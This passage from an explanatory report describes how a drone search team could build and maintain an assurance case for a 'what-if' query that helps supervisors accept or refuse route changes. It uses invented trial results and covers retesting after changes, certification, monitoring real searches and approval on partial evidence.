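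The other trials touch on what-if queries but don't test them. The people in Gyevnar and colleagues' surveys rated finished explanations instead of asking questions. Winikoff lists what-if questions as future work. Mercado and colleagues gave operators a second plan to compare with the first, which partly shows what would happen if the operator refused the first. But every level of transparency included the second plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

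None of these trials gave some operators a what-if query, withheld it from others, and compared how many right and wrong proposals each group accepted. So they can't show whether the drone team's effect requirement for its query is realistic.

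## Assembling the evidence and keeping it valid

So little evidence on what-if queries has been published that the drone team has to rely on its own tests. Someone outside the team then has to decide whether supervisors may use the query in real searches. An assurance case shows that person how the test results bear on the decision.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes three components of an assurance case: a top claim divided into sub-claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. The method comes from safety engineering. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), some countries require safety cases in certain industries, as the UK does for nuclear energy.

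The argument that links the evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. For example, the result "three failures in 181 simulated trials" supports a claim about real searches only if the trials resembled real searches in the ways that matter. The Department of Defense also wants the case to list and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. A defeater without a full answer leaves an *assurance deficit*, and every honest case has some. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024), quoting earlier work, defines an assurance deficit as "any knowledge gap that prohibits total or perfect confidence".

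The top claim should name the decision that the feature supports. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes Ward and Habli's template for arguing that a machine-learning model is interpretable, whose first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability. The drone team needs its query because a supervisor has to accept or refuse route changes, so the top claim should be that the query supports this decision, not that the query is transparent.

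### Different cases for different readers

Tate argues that assurance depends on who must trust the system, how much confidence that person needs given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. A commander needs enough justified confidence to deploy the system. An operator needs to rely on it appropriately, which also depends on interface design, training and practice. A regulator needs to know that it complies with the rules. In the drone example, the head of the rescue service has the commander's role.

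| Reader | Decision | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Whether to rely on this answer now | When answers have been wrong, and what they leave out |
| Head of the rescue service | Whether to use the query in searches | Its effect on decisions by people with the same training as her staff |
| Regulator | Whether the system meets the rules | Test methods, software versions and results for each rule |

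A supervisor with five minutes to decide can use a one-page card but not a 300-page test record, while a regulator can't check anything from the card. In one of Tate's examples, American Airlines publicised that its first flight after bringing back the Boeing 737 Max carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That might reassure passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

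### The case for the what-if query

The top claim could be: "In searches with up to four drones and winds up to 12 metres per second, trained supervisors make better decisions about route changes with the what-if query (running on planner version 3.2) than without it." The four sub-claims follow the links from answer to outcome. All the results are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest objection |
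|---|---|---|
| **Truth:** the drones do what the answers predict. | In simulation, no more than 4 failures in 181 trials for each of five classes of question. In real flights, no failures in 59 trials in winds up to 8 metres per second, and none in 12 trials in stronger winds. | Twelve flights are too few, and the simulator may contain the same errors as the query. |
| **Understanding:** supervisors take the answers to mean what they mean. | 37 of 40 supervisors could say what the drone would do, what refusing would delay and what the prediction left out. | They read the answers in a quiet room. |
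| **Reliance:** supervisors accept fewer wrong proposals without refusing many more right ones. | In a trial with 60 supervisors in each group, the query cut acceptance of wrong proposals from 80 to 56 per cent. Refusals of right ones rose from 10 to 11 per cent. | One proposal in five was wrong, twice the real rate, so the supervisors may have been unusually wary. |
| **Mission:** the search goes better. | In simulated searches, the drones covered the most promising ground six minutes sooner, and supervisors noticed a planted warm shape as quickly as before. | Nobody has compared real searches with and without the query. |

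The team can answer the objection about the quiet room by freezing a busy simulated search and asking the same questions. It can test some supervisors at the real error rate, although they will need longer sessions. It has no good answer yet to the objection about real searches. This gap is serious because the image-reading aids in Tate's medical example also did well in experiments but then failed to improve detection in clinics.

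A reviewer should also check whether the four rows describe the same query. If the team used planner version 3.1 for the real flights, or reworded the answers after the comprehension test, every row might still be true, but together they wouldn't support the top claim.

Evidence from different methods is stronger than more evidence from one method, provided the methods can go wrong independently. For example, real flights add more to simulator results than a second simulator with the same battery model would, because an error in that model would affect both simulators. Chance and colleagues describe corroborative verification, which combines consistent results from methods such as formal proof and testing.

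### A case that looks complete

Suppose another supplier submits a case with the same simulated trials and real flights. Its only evidence for the sub-claim that supervisors rely on the query appropriately is a questionnaire of 200 supervisors, in which the query raised average trust from 4.6 to 5.8 out of 7. The case lists evidence for every sub-claim, and the sample is larger than the drone team's.

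The case still fails, because trust would probably also have risen if the query had persuaded supervisors to accept everything. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks it equally likely that the query improves reliance and that it merely persuades. If trust scores rise for 90 per cent of helpful features and 85 per cent of merely persuasive ones, a rise should increase her estimate that the query helps from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85)). If 80 per cent of helpful features and 5 per cent of merely persuasive ones would pass an operator trial, a pass should instead increase her estimate to about 94 per cent (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05)).

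Adding participants would only make the measured rise in trust more precise. The supplier can either run an operator trial or reduce the claim to "supervisors say they trust the query". The questionnaire supports that reduced claim, but it gives nobody a reason to approve the query.

### What makes the evidence out of date

Test results apply to the particular system, task and group of people tested. *E-LENS (2025)* makes this point about machine learning, where developers keep changing the data and the model, so the assurance case needs continual updates.

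**A new planner or model** is the most obvious change. It can make the drones behave differently from the predictions, and it can undermine the evidence on reliance even when the planner improves. Suppose version 4 automatically adds ground teams' radio reports to the search record, and the only wrong proposals left are the four in every 100 that come from bad forecasts. The query can't expose those errors, so it no longer helps the supervisor catch wrong proposals.

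**A new mission** may not require any change to the software. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which operators learned to use against moving vehicles. Drone supervisors might likewise start using the query to decide when a ground team should turn back, although the engineers tested only its predictions about drones.

**New operators** may read the answers differently, especially if the service replaces experienced supervisors with volunteers.

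Operators who were in the original trial change as they become familiar with the system. After 50 correct answers, a supervisor may stop reading the line that lists what the prediction leaves out, or she may learn the planner's weak points so well that she no longer needs the query. Tate gives no data on how fast experience changes trust.

### Which tests to repeat

| Change | Tests a script can run | Tests that need flights or people |
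|---|---|---|
| New planner version | All simulated accuracy and speed trials, and a comparison of the old and new planners' mistakes | A sample of real flights, plus the operator trial if the kinds of mistake have changed |
| Retrained image-recognition model | Recorded images, and simulated trials in which a sighting affects the route | Flights over people and warm rocks, plus the operator trial if the kinds of mistake have changed |
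| New wording or screen layout | A check that the displayed figures match the computed ones | The comprehension test and a small operator trial |
| New mission | Simulated trials in the new terrain and weather | New interviews about decisions, then real flights, the comprehension test and the operator trial |
| New operators | None | The comprehension test, plus the operator trial if their training or experience differs |
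| Growing familiarity | A report on how often supervisors open the query | The operator trial, with experienced supervisors |

The five classes of question need 905 simulated trials. If each takes two minutes, ten computers can finish them in about three hours, so the team can run them every night as *regression tests*, which are tests that engineers rerun to see whether a change has broken something.

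Repeated testing gives bad software more chances to pass. A query that is right only 95 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for any given class. If the supplier submits 20 versions with the same accuracy, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes that test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The team should therefore record every attempt, and use fresh questions and a stricter pass mark for the version it intends to release.

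To reduce retesting, the Department of Defense suggests *code isolation*, which means keeping critical software separate so that changes elsewhere need only limited tests. This adds upfront cost and needs a modular design. The team also has to be careful about what it calls noncritical. For example, shortening "No drone searches the ravine until 15:20" to "Ravine unsearched until 15:20" makes the message false if a ground team has already walked the ravine, even though the edit looks cosmetic.

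US rules for weapons take a similar approach to changes. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. New operating states need their own tests, and changes to how the system moves between states may require repeating operational testing of the whole system. These rules may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS.

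### Certification and testing after approval

The Department of Defense, in its September 2025 guidebook, describes three practices that suit a system whose abilities keep changing.

*Task-based certification* approves a system for particular tasks, much as human trainees gain qualifications one at a time. Testers break a mission into smaller tasks, set measures such as accuracy and completion time, and run realistic scenarios. The certifying authority withholds certification for any task without enough evidence. The drone team might first seek approval for the software to answer questions about keeping the current route, then questions about sending a drone to another sector. The software should decline any question it isn't approved to answer, because a busy supervisor won't remember which questions are approved.

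The department presents this as a shift away from passing or failing individual requirements. The team still needs its separate requirements for the query, because a scenario can show that supervisors make bad decisions but not why. The department also acknowledges that judging complex tasks can be subjective and that realistic scenarios take time to develop.

*Continuous testing* starts early in development and continues for as long as the system is in use. Developers and testers work as one team, test small components as well as the whole system, and use each result to plan the next test. One obstacle is that a supplier whose contract ends at delivery has no duty to keep testing. The department notes that its current policies don't always support continuous testing.

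*Post-acceptance testing* takes place after the system enters service. It combines monitoring, exercises in realistic conditions, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. Its main purpose is to find rare faults. A fault that affects one question in 10,000 has only about a 9 per cent chance of appearing in 905 trials, but a service that asks 50,000 questions a year should expect it about five times a year. Testing in service costs money and can disrupt real work, so the drone team should hold its exercises on days without a search.

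### Monitoring real searches

The software can log each question and answer, the planner version, the supervisor's decision and what the drones then did. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop held by the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS, favours such passive collection because it doesn't disturb the operator.

The team can use the log to check predictions only for orders that supervisors gave. If the supervisor accepts the move to the ravine, nobody finds out whether Drone 2 would have finished the ridge at 14:40. Suppose supervisors refuse 60 of 450 proposals in a season, each time after asking what would follow. The team can then check 60 predictions. If the query's answers are still right 95 per cent of the time, about three of the 60 should be wrong, and there is only a 3 per cent chance that seven or more will be. The team could agree beforehand to investigate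 if seven or more are wrong. It should also examine every serious miss individually, such as a drone landing with almost no charge.

Override rates are harder to interpret. If supervisors used to refuse 13 per cent of proposals and now refuse 5 per cent, the planner may have improved, or the supervisors may have stopped checking. To find out which, a panel like the one in the operator trial can review a random sample of accepted and refused proposals. The sample has to include accepted proposals because overreliance would appear there.

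The team should also compare decisions made with and without the query, but interpret the difference cautiously. Supervisors probably open the query more often for difficult proposals, so they may make more mistakes when they open it even if it helps.

### Deciding on partial evidence

An approving authority rarely gets a case without gaps. Tate describes a choice between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and limiting their use to what the evidence can support. The authority can restrict use of the query, withdraw the query or ask for more tests, and the best choice depends on which sub-claim is weak.

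In the drone team's case, the evidence on reliance is imprecise but good enough for approval. Wrong acceptances fell by 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, and wrong refusals rose by 1 point, with a margin of about 5. Suppose, as before, that accepting a wrong proposal does five times as much harm as refusing a right one, and that ten proposals in 100 are wrong. Without the query, the total harm per 100 proposals is 5 × 8 + 9 = 49. With the query, using the least favourable figures within the margins (a fall of 15 points and a rise of 6), it is 5 × 6.5 + 14.4 = 46.9, which is still slightly lower. The supplier may nevertheless lose its payment if the contract requires the trial to rule out a reduction of less than a quarter, which here is 20 points.

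The evidence on strong winds is much weaker. Twelve correct predictions in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the query is right more than about 78 per cent of the time. A restriction works well here because software can enforce it. The query can run when the forecast wind is 8 metres per second or less, and display "Outside the tested range" above that. The supervisor then loses the query on windy days, when she may need it most, so the authority should also ask for the remaining 47 of the 59 planned flights. If one flying day in five is windy enough and the team manages six flights on each, that will take about 40 flying days.

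If the operator trial had shown supervisors accepting more wrong proposals with the query, restricting the query wouldn't help, because no software setting can identify the supervisors it would mislead. The authority should then withdraw the query until the supplier has redesigned it and run a new trial. Withdrawal also makes sense if monitoring finds a series of false answers that nobody can explain.

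Any restricted approval should have an end date. Once supervisors use the query every day, the service has little reason to pay for the remaining flights, and without a deadline the team may never fly them.
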